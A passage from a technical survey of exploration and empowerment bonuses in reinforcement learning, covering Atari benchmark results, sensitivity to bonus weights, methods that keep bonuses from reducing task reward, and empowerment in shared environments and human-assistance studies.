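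A working remote control is far more attractive to an agent with an empowerment bonus. An agent that can select any of 30 channels has $\log_2 30 \approx 4.9$ bits of empowerment at every step, even if the programmes are useless and it already knows them all. By the junction formula, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and no control elsewhere, a bonus weight above 0.002 keeps the agent from a goal one step away worth 1 unit. A curious agent would lose interest in the remote once it had learned exactly what each button does.

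The next table compares the bonuses without rescaling, for an agent that learns well:

| Bonus | Static the agent cannot affect | Button for a random picture | Remote that selects the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error in pixels | Persists | Persists | Fades |
| Prediction error in inverse-dynamics features | Close to zero | Persists | Fades |
| Information gain | Fades | Fades | Fades |
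| One-step empowerment | 0 bits | 0.9 bits per step | 4.9 bits per step |

Prediction error and empowerment therefore have nearly opposite weaknesses. Viteri and colleagues' alarm machine exploits the weakness of empowerment with its controllable display.

### Sixty Atari games

Much of the enthusiasm for novelty bonuses came from results on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but the methods tested on it also differed in their learning algorithms and amounts of training. In *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) gave each method the same learning algorithm, Rainbow, and the same 200 million frames of training. They tested RND, ICM and pseudo-counts from two image models, CTS and PixelCNN, on 60 games. They compared these with a baseline that explored only by making occasional random moves, and with noisy networks, which use no bonus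 and explore by adding learned random variation to the network's connections.

After tuning the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, they obtained these average scores, shown here for seven of the games:

| Game | Random moves | RND | Pseudo-counts (CTS) | ICM | Noisy networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 780 | 5,199 | 5,028 | 2,796 | 2,435 |
| *Gravitar* | 1,999 | 1,246 | 1,442 | 1,333 | 1,338 |
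| *Venture* | 1,592 | 1,555 | 1,356 | 1,556 | 1,646 |
| *Seaquest* | 16,045 | 11,821 | 27,028 | 15,470 | 20,898 |
| *Space Invaders* | 4,172 | 3,232 | 2,229 | 4,936 | 9,719 |
| *Chopper Command* | 12,578 | 2,675 | 12,133 | 11,595 | 9,556 |
| *Enduro* | 2,153 | 2,176 | 2,185 | 32 | 2,264 |

On *Montezuma's Revenge*, every bonus beat the baseline, but RND had no clear advantage over the older pseudo-counts. On *Gravitar* and *Venture*, which also have sparse rewards, the baseline did at least as well as the bonuses. Over all 60 games, RND's final score was higher than the baseline's in 25 and lower in 34. Noisy networks beat the baseline in 44 games.

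Scores fell sharply with some bonuses. In *Enduro*, the ICM agent scored 1,683 after 50 million frames, 238 after 100 million and 32 after 200 million. The scores alone do not show whether the agent was pursuing surprises instead of racing or whether training had become unstable.

Ali Taïga and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the game they had used to tune the bonuses. They retuned RND and CTS on five other games, and the overall result stayed the same. Training for a billion frames did not help on the games with sparse rewards, except for RND on *Montezuma's Revenge*.

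They suggest that Rainbow already provides some of the benefit of a bonus. It stores past experience and replays surprising moments more often, so an agent that finds a rare reward by chance can learn from it many times without a bonus for going back. Researchers had classed *Gravitar* and *Venture* as hard to explore because a weaker learner failed on them.

Since then, no single method has become the best choice for every task, and Liu and Liu still described this as an open problem in 2025. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* strengthens the case for learning progress in noisy worlds, but three Atari games and *Montezuma's Revenge* are too few to reverse the finding from 60 games.

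### When the task reward makes a bonus redundant

"Sparse" describes how often a reward arrives, which may be the wrong thing to measure. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, August 2026) examined tasks in which the agent must remember what it has seen. It tested two novelty bonuses that start afresh in each episode. E3B rewards every observation according to how much it differs from earlier ones in the episode. NovelD rewards only first visits within an episode that lead to something less familiar. The experiments combined these bonuses with five kinds of memory and with no memory, using ten runs per combination and a bonus weight of 0.03.

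In one task, the agent saw ten symbols in a fixed order and had to reproduce them backwards. Its actions could not affect which symbols it saw, so it had nothing to explore. Neither bonus changed any success rate by more than 8 percentage points.

In another task, the agent had to find an invisible path across a grid. Each wrong step sent it back to the start, so it had to remember which steps were safe. The researchers changed the task reward while keeping everything else the same. With a memory architecture called RetNet, the success rates were:

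| Task reward | No bonus | E3B | NovelD |
|---|---|---|---|
| For reaching the goal only | 16% | 56% | 53% |
| Also for each new step along the path | 75% | 61% | 78% |
| Also for returning to known tiles | 7% | 55% | 53% |
| For the goal, with a small cost for each wrong step | 0% | 55% | 57% |

Rewarding progress along the path taught the agent what it had to remember. The bonuses then added little, and E3B reduced success by 14 percentage points. Rewards for returning to known tiles were just as frequent but taught the agent nothing useful, and both bonuses still helped. Frequent rewards therefore make a bonus redundant only if they teach the agent what the task requires.

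Neither bonus is potential-based, and Malegaonkar and colleagues warn that both may change the best policy. The experiments do not rule this out, because they measured only what agents learned with one algorithm in small worlds with discrete actions.

The agent's memory limited how much a bonus could help. On the path task with a reward only for reaching the goal, E3B raised the success rate by 40 percentage points with RetNet but by only 4 with a GRU, an older kind of memory network. Without memory, E3B lowered the rate from 6% to almost zero; the agent visited more of the grid but could not use what it found.

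The penalty for wrong steps did not change the best policy, since an agent that follows the path never incurs it. But the agents had to make mistakes to find the path, and without a bonus they learned to stay on tiles they had already found to be safe until time ran out. Both bonuses prevented this, although E3B's was 2.6 times the penalty for a wrong step and NovelD's only 0.3 times. A bonus can therefore keep an agent moving even when it is smaller than the penalty.

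## Tests of the bonus weight and of methods that protect the task

Most of the empowerment experiments above report a single bonus weight for each task. A few studies have varied the weight, and several groups have developed methods to stop a bonus from reducing task reward, nearly all of them for novelty bonuses.

### Why a weight rarely transfers

The weight β has meaning only in relation to the size of the task reward. Multiplying the task reward by ten has the same effect on the best policy as dividing β by ten. Take the junction with 3 bits of empowerment, a goal one step away and γ = 0.99, and keep β at 0.01:

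| Reward for reaching the goal | Equivalent weight if the goal paid 10 | Threshold for β | Best policy at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.0033 | Stay at the junction forever |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.033 | Go to the goal |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.33 | Go to the goal |

A designer who pays 1 instead of 10 for the goal has not changed the task, but the agent now never completes it.

Real tasks differ by more than this. For six Atari games, *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) lists the weight at which a random network distillation (RND) bonus is about as large as the task reward. That weight is 5 in *Venture*, 30 in *Yars' Revenge* and 388 in *Enduro*. Even Massari and colleagues' three small grid worlds, which all gave a reward of 1 for success, ended up with empowerment weights that differed by a factor of eight.

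Episode length matters because the agent collects the bonus at every step but the goal reward only once. Without discounting, an agent that stays at the junction with β = 0.01 collects 3 units in a 100-step episode and 30 units in a 1,000-step episode. If reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, staying at the junction yields less than the goal in the shorter episode but more in the longer one. Raising the discount factor has an effect similar to lengthening the episode when the goal is close.

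The size of the bonus also depends on how empowerment is estimated. An estimate in bits is numerically 44% larger than the same estimate in natural units (nats), and an estimator with more skills has a higher maximum value.

The size of the bonus also changes during training. Novelty bonuses start high and shrink. An empowerment bonus that relies on a learned decoder can do the opposite, because the agent earns no bonus for control while the decoder is untrained. With a fixed weight, a bonus that grows this way has little effect early in training, when the agent most needs guidance, and its strongest effect later, when the agent should be finishing the task.

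### A bonus for the highest empowerment reached

Garg and colleagues ran the most careful test so far of a potential-empowerment bonus on tasks with sparse rewards. They designed the bonus so that the agent would lose nothing by leaving a state with high empowerment.

They therefore train a network $B$ to predict the highest empowerment found anywhere on the trajectory that contains a given step:

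$$\min_B\; \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(B(s_t,a_t)-\max_{k}\hat{\mathcal{E}}(s_k)\Big)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat{\mathcal{E}}$ is the paper's estimator, trained on recorded data and then frozen, and $k$ runs over the whole trajectory, before and after step $t$. If the agent leaves a 1-bit dead end, passes a 3-bit junction and enters a 1-bit corridor, the target is 3 bits at every step, including those after the junction. The prediction rises as the agent walks towards the junction.

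Some distortion is still possible. If the goal is close to the start and the direct route misses the junction, $B$ favours a detour. The network's only inputs are the current state and action, so its output cannot depend on whether the agent has already been to the junction. If a corridor square occurs equally often in trajectories that passed the junction and in trajectories that never exceeded 1 bit, its average target is 2 bits. An agent that has just come from the junction then has some reason to turn back.

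Garg and colleagues remove these incentives by reducing β linearly to zero over the first half of training, so the agent trains without the bonus for the second half. They report that this worked better than a constant weight.

#### Results

The underlying agent learns to reach goals. Its critic scores how likely an action is to lead to the current goal, and its policy maximises that score plus $\beta B$ and an entropy bonus. Half of each training batch comes from recorded data. In the four tasks, a simulated ant crosses a maze, a point crosses a maze with random teleporters, the ant pushes a ball to a target, and a robot arm moves a cube. Garg and colleagues combined these tasks with different recordings to make nine settings, and used five runs per method.

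| Task | Recorded data | Weight chosen | Compared with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cube | Goal-directed | 10 | Better |
| Cube | With heavy noise | 30 | Better |
| Ant maze | Long routes | 30 | Better |
| Ant maze | Short segments | 10 | Better |
| Ant maze | Almost random | 10 | About the same |
| Teleporter maze | Long routes | 30 | About the same |
| Teleporter maze | Short segments | 10 | Better |
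| Ball | Long routes | 10 | About the same |
| Ball | Short segments | 10 | About the same |

The bonus also helped when added to other methods. Adding it to RND improved results in the cube task and both mazes. Adding it to SUPE, which explores with skills learned from the recordings, sped up learning in the cube task and the ant maze.

The failure on the ball task is surprising because the estimator's values are highest next to the ball. One possible explanation is that the estimate drops sharply when the ant kicks the ball away, as the task may require. Garg and colleagues did not test this.

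They conclude that the bonus, at the best of the three weights they tried in each setting (3, 10 and 30), did no harm where it did not help. Even if a bonus had no effect, the best of three independent averages would be about 0.85 standard errors too high. The agent without a bonus had no such choice of settings, though RND did.

Garg and colleagues published the full sweep of bonus weights for two settings. With goal-directed recordings of the cube, a weight of 10 worked best and a weight of 3 was only slightly better than no bonus. In the ant maze with long routes, all three weights helped. The best weight for the same cube task was 10 with one set of recordings and 30 with the other, so a weight can transfer poorly even when the task doesn't change. Each set of recordings produced its own estimator, and the two estimators may have had different scales.

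These weights aren't comparable with Massari and colleagues' much smaller 0.0001, because Garg and colleagues add the bonus to the critic's score, while Massari and colleagues add it to the reward.

### Sweeps with novelty bonuses

In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021), Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues tested nine bonus weights from 0.01 to 100 in two small worlds. In DeepSea, the agent descends a square grid one row at a time, moving left or right, and earns a reward of 1 only if it reaches the bottom right corner. Random moves succeed about once in a thousand attempts with 10 rows and once in a billion with 30. Seeking novelty helps with the task here because the goal is in the corner that is hardest to reach.

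In Hallway, the novelty bonus conflicts with the task reward. The agent walks along a corridor to a goal, earns 1 unit on first reaching it, and then earns another for every 10 steps it stays there. Empty cells may continue beyond the goal, so the bonus can draw the agent onwards when the task rewards it for staying.

In DeepSea with 10 rows, the ordinary agents performed adequately with many bonus weights but badly with large ones. In Hallway, no method learned much with very small or very large weights, and small changes in the weight could determine whether an agent learned at all.

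Schäfer and colleagues also tested how fast the bonus should fade by varying how much each visit added to a state's count, from 0.01 to 100. With a bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$, an increment of 100 reduces the bonus to 0.1 after one visit, while an increment of 0.01 takes 10,000 visits to do the same. The bonus had little effect on exploration when it faded too fast and disrupted training when it faded too slowly.

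They also object to the usual practice of tuning the weight and reporting only the best result. A search over weights is itself a form of exploration, because it can find the setting that happens to steer the agent to the solution. Improvement that came from the search then appears in the published curve as an effect of the bonus.

Chen and colleagues varied the RND bonus in their six Atari games from far smaller than the task reward to far larger. No relative size worked in every game. A bonus about as large as the task reward greatly improved RND's score in *James Bond* but lowered it in *Yars' Revenge*. Researchers regard *James Bond* as easy to explore, yet a large bonus did better there than a very small one, so the difficulty of exploring a game was not a reliable guide to the right weight.

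### Normalising rewards and fading the bonus

Chen and colleagues normalise the task reward to handle differences in scale, dividing each reward by a running measure of how much the task reward varies. They also tested a version that normalises the task reward and gradually reduces the bonus. The table gives average scores over at least five runs for six of their 61 games. The last column shows results for their own method, a constraint explained below, which also uses normalised rewards.

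| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, normalised | RND, normalised and fading | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| *James Bond* | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| *Star Gunner* | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
| *Venture* | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| *Gopher* | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
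| *Kung-Fu Master* | 47,267 | 66,954 | 48,944 | 47,403 | 48,329 |

Normalisation alone removed the damage that RND had done in *James Bond*, but it also removed nearly all of RND's benefit in *Kung-Fu Master*. Dividing by a running measure makes rewards more uniform across games, but it doesn't show which games require the agent to explore.

Fading the bonus takes little computation and generally improved on plain RND. Its weakness is that the schedule can only reduce the bonus. In *Carnival*, Chen and colleagues' adaptive method gave the bonus more influence near the end of training, and the score jumped at the same time.

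### One policy to explore and another for the task

Schäfer and colleagues train two policies instead of reducing the bonus. An exploring policy acts in the world and learns from the task reward plus the bonus. A task policy learns from the same experience using only the task reward, and the method is judged by this policy's performance. The bonus therefore affects the task policy only through the data it learns from.

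They compared this arrangement with ordinary training at a weight of 1. The next table shows returns averaged over the whole of training and five runs, for agents that use advantage actor-critic and a count-based bonus:

| Task | No bonus | Bonus, one policy | Bonus, separate task policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSea, 14 rows | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| DeepSea, 20 rows | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Hallway, goal 20 cells away, 20 more beyond | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
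| Hallway, goal 30 cells away, none beyond | 0.28 | −0.33 | 0.55 |
| Hallway, goal 30 cells away, 30 more beyond | 0.42 | −0.06 | 0.22 |

The second policy hurt performance where novelty leads straight to the goal. It helped in the hallways, where the agent has to stop exploring to do well, but in the longest hallway the agent would still have done better without the bonus.

Separate policies also made the agent less sensitive to the bonus weight. In DeepSea with 10 rows, two of the three versions came close to the best possible return at almost every weight. In Hallway the improvement was slight, and the deep Q-network version did poorly even at the default weight.

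The main difficulty is that the task policy learns from the exploring policy's behaviour. To correct for this, the actor-critic versions weight each step by the task policy's probability of taking the action divided by the exploring policy's. If those probabilities are 90% and 1%, the step gets a weight of 90. Schäfer and colleagues found that these ratios became unstable, which apparently caused some of the sudden drops in return.

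They therefore tried penalising the two policies for diverging, which made returns steadier. They also trained the exploring policy on the bonus alone. The task policy still solved DeepSea, but it seemed to do worse in Hallway, where the bonus did not reward the exploring policy for staying at the goal, so it supplied few examples of staying there. The method's other drawback is the computation needed to train a second policy.

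### Choosing among weights during training

A designer who does not know the right weight can train policies for many weights at once. Never Give Up, an agent DeepMind introduced in 2020, used one network to represent policies with different weights on a novelty bonus. One policy had a weight of zero, so it was trained only on the task reward. All the policies learned from shared experience.

Agent57, its successor from the same year, added a rule that tried each policy and increasingly selected those that had recently earned the most task reward. It was the first agent to exceed the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a widely used Atari set, though the hardest games took tens of billions of frames. Agent57 also changed how returns were estimated, so its success does not show how much choosing the weights helped on its own.

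Sweeping the weights becomes impractical with several bonuses, since five possible weights for each of six bonuses would give 15,625 settings. *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (2026) describes a method that chooses the weights on a predefined set of rewards during training and can use different weights at different times. Its performance generally improved with more rewards, while that of a competing method, SOL, declined. A designer can therefore include a bonus that may be useful only occasionally without first finding the right weight for it.

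### A constraint on the task return

Chen and colleagues put the protection of the task into the objective itself. In the notation used earlier, $T(\pi)$ is a policy's task return, $C(\pi)$ is its total bonus and $\pi^*$ is the best policy for the task. They seek

$$\max_{\pi}\; T(\pi)+\beta C(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(\pi)=T(\pi^*)$$

If an agent could solve this exactly, the bonus would only break ties between policies that are equally good for the task. But nobody knows the best task return while the agent is still learning. Chen and colleagues replace it with the return of a second policy, $\pi_{\text{task}}$, trained on the task reward, and turn the constraint into a penalty with an adjustable strength $\mu$:

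$$\min_{\mu\ge 0}\;\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\pi_{\text{task}}}\;(1+\mu)\,T(\pi)+\beta C(\pi)-\mu\,T(\pi_{\text{task}})$$

The algorithm alternates between two stages:

1. The mixed policy $\pi$ acts, and its experience is used to improve the task policy.
2. The task policy acts, and its experience is used to improve the mixed policy.

It switches stage when the objective stops improving. At the end of each second stage, it updates the penalty with a small step size $\eta$:

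$$\mu \leftarrow \mu-\eta\,\big(T(\pi)-T(\pi_{\text{task}})\big)$$

If the mixed policy earns less task reward than the task policy, $\mu$ rises and the effective weight of the bonus, $\beta/(1+\mu)$, falls. This weight is two thirds of $\beta$ at the starting value of $\mu = 0.5$ and a tenth of $\beta$ at $\mu = 9$. If neither policy has found any reward, their returns are equal and the bonus keeps its weight.

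Chen and colleagues compared runs in pairs across 61 Atari games. An agent with an ordinary RND bonus beat an agent with no bonus in 49% of comparisons, which is no better than chance. The constrained agent beat the agent with no bonus in 65% of comparisons (95% confidence interval 62% to 67%) and the agent with a fading bonus in 59%. It also outperformed RND on the six games, even when RND's bonus weight was tuned for each game.

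Protecting the task lowered scores on some games where RND was useful. Chen and colleagues compared the methods on 30 games chosen because RND had beaten the task reward alone, a selection that favours RND. Across these games, RND's median score was 1.22 times that of the agent without a bonus, and the constrained agent's was 1.13 times. Chen and colleagues emphasise the averages, 385 for RND and 436 for the constrained agent, but these come almost entirely from *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent without a bonus scored close to zero. In *Gopher*, the constrained agent did worse than both the agent without a bonus and the agent with RND.

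The method needs two policies and two estimates of return, although they share most of a network. It also assumes that the policies stay similar, since each learns from the other's experience. The gains were less consistent when the bonus was prediction error in inverse-dynamics features and the settings were left unchanged. In *Enduro*, where that bonus had ruined the performance of Ali Taïga and colleagues' agent, the constraint could not switch the bonus off completely.

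Chen and colleagues' constraint can also make the bonus weight too small. Sukhija, Coros and colleagues (2024), in *MaxInfoRL*, added a cost for large actions to simulated control tasks, so that until an agent finds the solution, any exploration lowers its task return and it does best by keeping still. When they applied the constraint to soft actor-critic, it quickly drove the bonus weight to zero, and the agent did poorly. This was a rival team's implementation with a different learning algorithm, but the mechanism is plausible because the constraint compares the agent with the best policy found so far, which may be a bad one.

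### Automatic tuning in MaxInfoRL

Sukhija and colleagues set the weight by asking how informative the agent's actions are. They estimate information gain from disagreement among several learned models, relative to the noise in the environment:

$$I(s,a)=\sum_j \log\left(1+\frac{\sigma_j^2(s,a)}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $\sigma_j^2$ is the models' disagreement about the $j$-th feature of the next state or about the reward, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise. A feature whose disagreement equals the noise contributes 1 bit.

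The method keeps a slower-changing copy of the policy. The weight rises when the current policy chooses less informative actions than the copy would, and falls when it chooses more informative ones. The designer doesn't have to specify a target amount of information, which would depend on the task and on what the agent had already learned.

Over five runs per task, soft actor-critic with this bonus matched or beat all the alternatives on a range of simulated robots. The alternatives included a fixed-weight bonus and agents that spent the first quarter of training only exploring. The advantage was clear on the tasks that penalised large actions. In one of them, the agent effectively learned to swing up a pendulum within 10,000 steps. The bonus slightly delayed learning on a task where a humanoid only had to stand, which needs little exploration.

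The tuning rule does not use the task return. Sukhija and colleagues prove that learning converges for the combined objective, but, as with Leibfried and colleagues' proof, that objective may not favour the best policy for the task. Information gain tends to fade, which protects the task. The method requires more computation because it trains several models and stores a second copy of the policy.

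### Paying a bonus and taking it back

Forbes and colleagues protect the task by making the agent repay the bonus. In the method they call PBIM, which Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, had introduced in a shorter paper, the agent receives its bonus $F_t$ as usual until the last step. It then pays back the total:

$$F'_{N-1}=-\sum_{n=0}^{N-2}\gamma^{\,n-(N-1)}F_n$$

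The factor $\gamma^{n-(N-1)}$ compensates for discounting. At γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a deduction of 2.7 on the last step, so the discounted bonus and deduction sum to zero. At γ = 0.9, the deduction would be about 34,000, which few learning algorithms could handle.

A more general method, generalised reward matching, subtracts each bonus after a chosen number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. The delay does not change which policy is best, but it affects learning. With a short delay, the agent soon learns that the bonus gives no net gain. With a long delay, the bonus influences the agent for longer, which can help or mislead it.

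#### Experiments on bonus hacking

The first test used a version of DoorKey, the key-and-door task that Massari and colleagues also used, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. The bonus was $\beta/n$ for the $n$-th visit to a state within an episode. The count restarts every episode, so this bonus never fades over training, which makes it more like empowerment than RND is.

An agent one step from the goal gains by waiting if $\beta/(n+1)$ exceeds $1-\gamma$, the cost of reaching the goal one step later. At β = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, waiting never pays. At β = 0.02 and γ = 0.995, it pays on squares the agent has visited once or twice, and at β = 0.025 on squares it has visited up to three times. The table shows the average number of steps per episode once the agent had learned the task:

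| Bonus | β = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | β = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | β = 0.025, γ = 0.995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.9 | Did not learn | Did not learn |
| Plain | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| Repaid at the end | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Repaid after 10 steps | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Repaid after 1 step | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

At the higher discount factor, the agent needed a bonus to learn at all, but the plain bonus made it take longer than necessary to finish the task. Taking the bonus back after 10 steps removed most of this delay and, at β = 0.025, cut the training needed from 6.1 million steps to 1.2 million.

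Taking back the bonuses at the end of the episode left the agent about 40% slower than the best methods. The theorem guarantees that the best policy stays the same, but this is the policy that perfect learning would find. The versions in the table that take back the bonuses also subtract the average bonus from each one. Without this step, taking them back at the end failed at both higher weights. The agent received positive bonuses throughout each episode and one large penalty at the end, so it could easily learn to avoid reaching the goal, which ends the episode.

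Forbes and colleagues report results from 16 parallel processes but no repeated training runs, so some of the differences in speed may be due to chance.

A second test used a task that needed no bonus, in which the agent had to walk along the edge of a cliff to a goal. Forbes and colleagues slowed down RND's learning so that its bonus would not fade. Without a bonus, the agent found the shortest path after about 500 episodes. With plain RND, it took about 4,000 episodes to reach a similar reward, and it settled on a worse path. When the method subtracted each bonus from the reward one step later, all ten runs ended with the shortest path. On a cliff four times as long, where Forbes and colleagues expected a bonus to be useful, the agent without one did as well as any other.

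This method needs almost no extra computation, which is its main advantage over a constraint or a second policy. But the designer has to choose the delay, and the best choice varied between experiments.

### Learned bonuses

Another option is to learn the bonus itself. In 2018, Zheng, Oh and Singh proposed adjusting a learned bonus so that a policy trained with it earns more task reward. In principle, this should correct a harmful bonus, but there may still be a weight to choose. An experiment with the card game Hanabi in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used this kind of bonus and still varied its weight, with ratios of bonus to task reward from about 1:99 to 99:1.

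*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) examines bonuses found by search and limits their total by design. The agent has four "needs", which grow over time and shrink when it sees, picks up, drops or toggles something. The bonus at each step is the fall in a weighted sum of the squared needs. Because rises and falls in this sum largely cancel out over an episode, the total bonus stays within fixed limits however long the episode lasts. With weights between −1 and 1, two policies can differ by at most 4 units of total bonus, so the agent can lose at most 4 units of task return.

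That is still more than the value of many goals. If all the weights are positive, an agent that could reset its needs directly would also earn the maximum bonus on its first step, without any of the behaviour the bonus is meant to encourage.

### Which methods have been tested with empowerment

| Method | Bonuses tested | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Highest value along the trajectory | Empowerment | A prediction network and complete trajectories |
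| Fading to zero | Empowerment, RND | Choosing a schedule |
| Normalised task reward | RND | Can remove a useful bonus |
| Separate task policy | Visit counts, prediction error | A second policy and unstable corrections |
| Choosing among weights (Agent57) | Novelty | Many policies and a great deal of training |
| Constraint on task return | RND, prediction error | A second policy |
| MaxInfoRL's tuning | Information gain, RND | Several models and a copy of the policy |
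| Repaying the bonus | Visit counts, RND | Choosing the delay |

Evidence from novelty bonuses may not carry over to empowerment bonuses, because novelty usually fades on its own. At the junction, with γ = 0.99, a goal worth 10 one step away and an initial weight of 1, Chen and colleagues' penalty would have to rise from 0.5 to about 29, and stay there, for leaving to be the better choice.

MaxInfoRL's rule could make the problem worse if empowerment replaced information gain. When the agent began to leave the junction, its actions would lead to less control than those of the slower copy, so the rule would raise the weight.

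Subtracting the bonus later looks more promising for some forms of empowerment. The guarantee excludes bonuses that depend on future actions, but Garg and colleagues' frozen estimate depends only on the current state, so training could add it at each step and subtract it later without changing the best policy. Their prediction of the highest value along a trajectory depends on the agent's future actions, and for that version they rely on fading the bonus out.

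## Experiments where other people or agents are affected

Most of the agents described so far acted alone in their environments. When an agent shares its environment with others, it can gain control by taking it from them, and a bonus for its own empowerment rewards this without accounting for the control they lose.

### Two agents and one doorway

Suppose agents A and B share a row of seven cells, and the middle cell is a doorway. The agents can pass each other anywhere except in the doorway, which holds only one of them. At each step an agent can move left, move right or stay. Its empowerment is the number of cells it can reach in three steps while the other agent stands still. B stands just to the right of the doorway.

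| Position of A | Cells A can reach | A's empowerment | Cells B can reach | B's empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cells left of the doorway | 5 | 2.32 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Just left of the doorway | 6 | 2.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| In the doorway | 7 | 2.81 bits | 3 | 1.58 bits |

When A moves from the first position into the doorway, it gains 0.49 bits and B loses 1 bit. A doesn't need a goal of hindering B to do this. It would stand in the doorway even if the building were empty, because it can reach the most cells from there.

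Suppose A maximises its own empowerment plus $w$ times B's. The doorway scores $2.81 + 1.58w$ and the cell beside it scores $2.58 + 2.58w$, so A leaves the doorway free only if $w$ is above 0.22. It blocks the doorway at any lower $w$, including zero and negative values, so an observer of this layout could not tell whether A was indifferent to B or trying to trap it.

### Companions and adversaries in games

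Game designers have used the sign of $w$ deliberately. Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018), in *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, describe a computer-controlled character that chooses the action with the highest expected value of

$$\alpha_A\,\mathcal{E}_A + \alpha_P\,\mathcal{E}_P + \alpha_T\,\mathcal{E}_T$$

Here $\mathcal{E}_A$ is the character's own empowerment and $\mathcal{E}_P$ is the player's. The third term, transfer empowerment, measures how much the character's actions can change what the player perceives, and it keeps the character close to the player. This approach is called coupled empowerment. The character becomes a companion with a reason to protect and help the player if the weight on the player's empowerment is positive, as *Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) describes, and an adversary if the weight is negative.

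Guckelsberger and colleagues tested the adversary in a dungeon game, usually with weights of 0.5, −0.5 and 0.1 and a horizon of three steps. On a platform surrounded by lava, it crowded the player to restrict their movement. When it could push, it shoved the player into the lava and blocked the way back. When it could also heal, it kept the player alive in the lava, but with too little health to get out. This gave the adversary something to control while leaving the player little control. With a lower weight on its own empowerment, the adversary let the player die.

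The healing served the character's own control, even though healing normally looks like help. An assistant with a bonus for its own influence over a person could likewise gain from keeping that person dependent. The experiments are hand-picked demonstrations without success rates, so they show what such a reward can produce but not how often.

### A proposal for robots

*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) suggests using similar quantities to guide robots around people. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws tell a robot not to harm humans, to obey them and to protect itself. Salge and Polani point out that even lawyers disagree about what counts as harm, and that a robot perceives the world quite differently from a person. They propose replacing the law against harm with a measure of the person's empowerment, the law of obedience with a measure of the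 person's influence over the robot, and the law of self-preservation with a measure of the robot's own empowerment.

They also criticise the usual safety measure, an emergency stop, because stopping can cause harm when the robot is doing something vital. A robot that preserves a person's empowerment would sometimes have to act rather than stop.

Salge and Polani intend these measures to be secondary to the robot's main job. The robot could, for example, use them to choose between actions that do the job equally well. A delivery robot with two equally quick routes would then take the one that leaves the doorway free. If the measures only break ties, they cannot reduce task reward. Chen and colleagues' constraint is also meant to avoid reducing it. Salge and Polani do not consider the measures a complete account of ethical behaviour.

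### Helping a person whose goal is unknown

An assistant usually has to guess what a person wants. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, instead reward it for the person's control:

$$R = R_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

They first tested the idea in a grid world. Heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and an assistant that did not know the person's goal could move the blocks. The comparison method inferred the goal from the person's movements. Over 100 trials with the person in the centre of the grid, the results were:

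| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Inference, two candidate goals including the true one | 100% | 2.6 |
| Inference, two candidate goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Inference, every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.3 |
| Human empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant that inferred the person's goal failed when it put a block on the true goal, because the person then waited beside the block and gave it no further clue. The empowerment assistant avoided this failure but needed nearly twice as many steps as a well-informed goal-inference assistant.

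#### The lander study

Du and colleagues then tested the bonus with real people in *Lunar Lander*, a difficult game in which the player fires thrusters to land between two flags. A learning "copilot" could override the player's controls. It received the lander's state and the player's last 20 inputs, but not the location of the flags.

Calculating empowerment would have taken too long, so the bonus was the variance of the lander's final position over ten random simulated flights. Random gusts of wind would raise this variance without giving anyone more control, so the substitute is suitable only for environments where noise is about the same everywhere.

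Twenty people played 50 episodes with each of two copilots, one with the bonus and one without. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% of the time without it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier (6.4 against 5.55 on a seven-point scale).

The evidence that participants felt more in control is weaker. Their average rating of control rose from 3.6 to 4.7, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions ($p = 0.175$). Participants commented that the copilot steadied the lander but took away some of their left and right control. A bonus meant to increase a person's control can therefore lead an assistant to take over some of the controls.

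The result also depended on the bonus weight. Du and colleagues tested weights from 0.00001 to 10 with simulated pilots and chose 0.001. When the weight was too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, which prevented landing. They attribute this to overemphasising stability. The hovering also resembles the behaviour of the agent that never leaves the junction, since a lander on the ground can reach few other places.

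### Learning the effect of a person's actions

Simulating random futures becomes impractical in complex worlds. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, instead estimate effective empowerment from experience. The assistant's reward is an estimate of

$$\log_2\frac{P(s_+\mid s, a_{\text{human}})}{P(s_+\mid s)}$$

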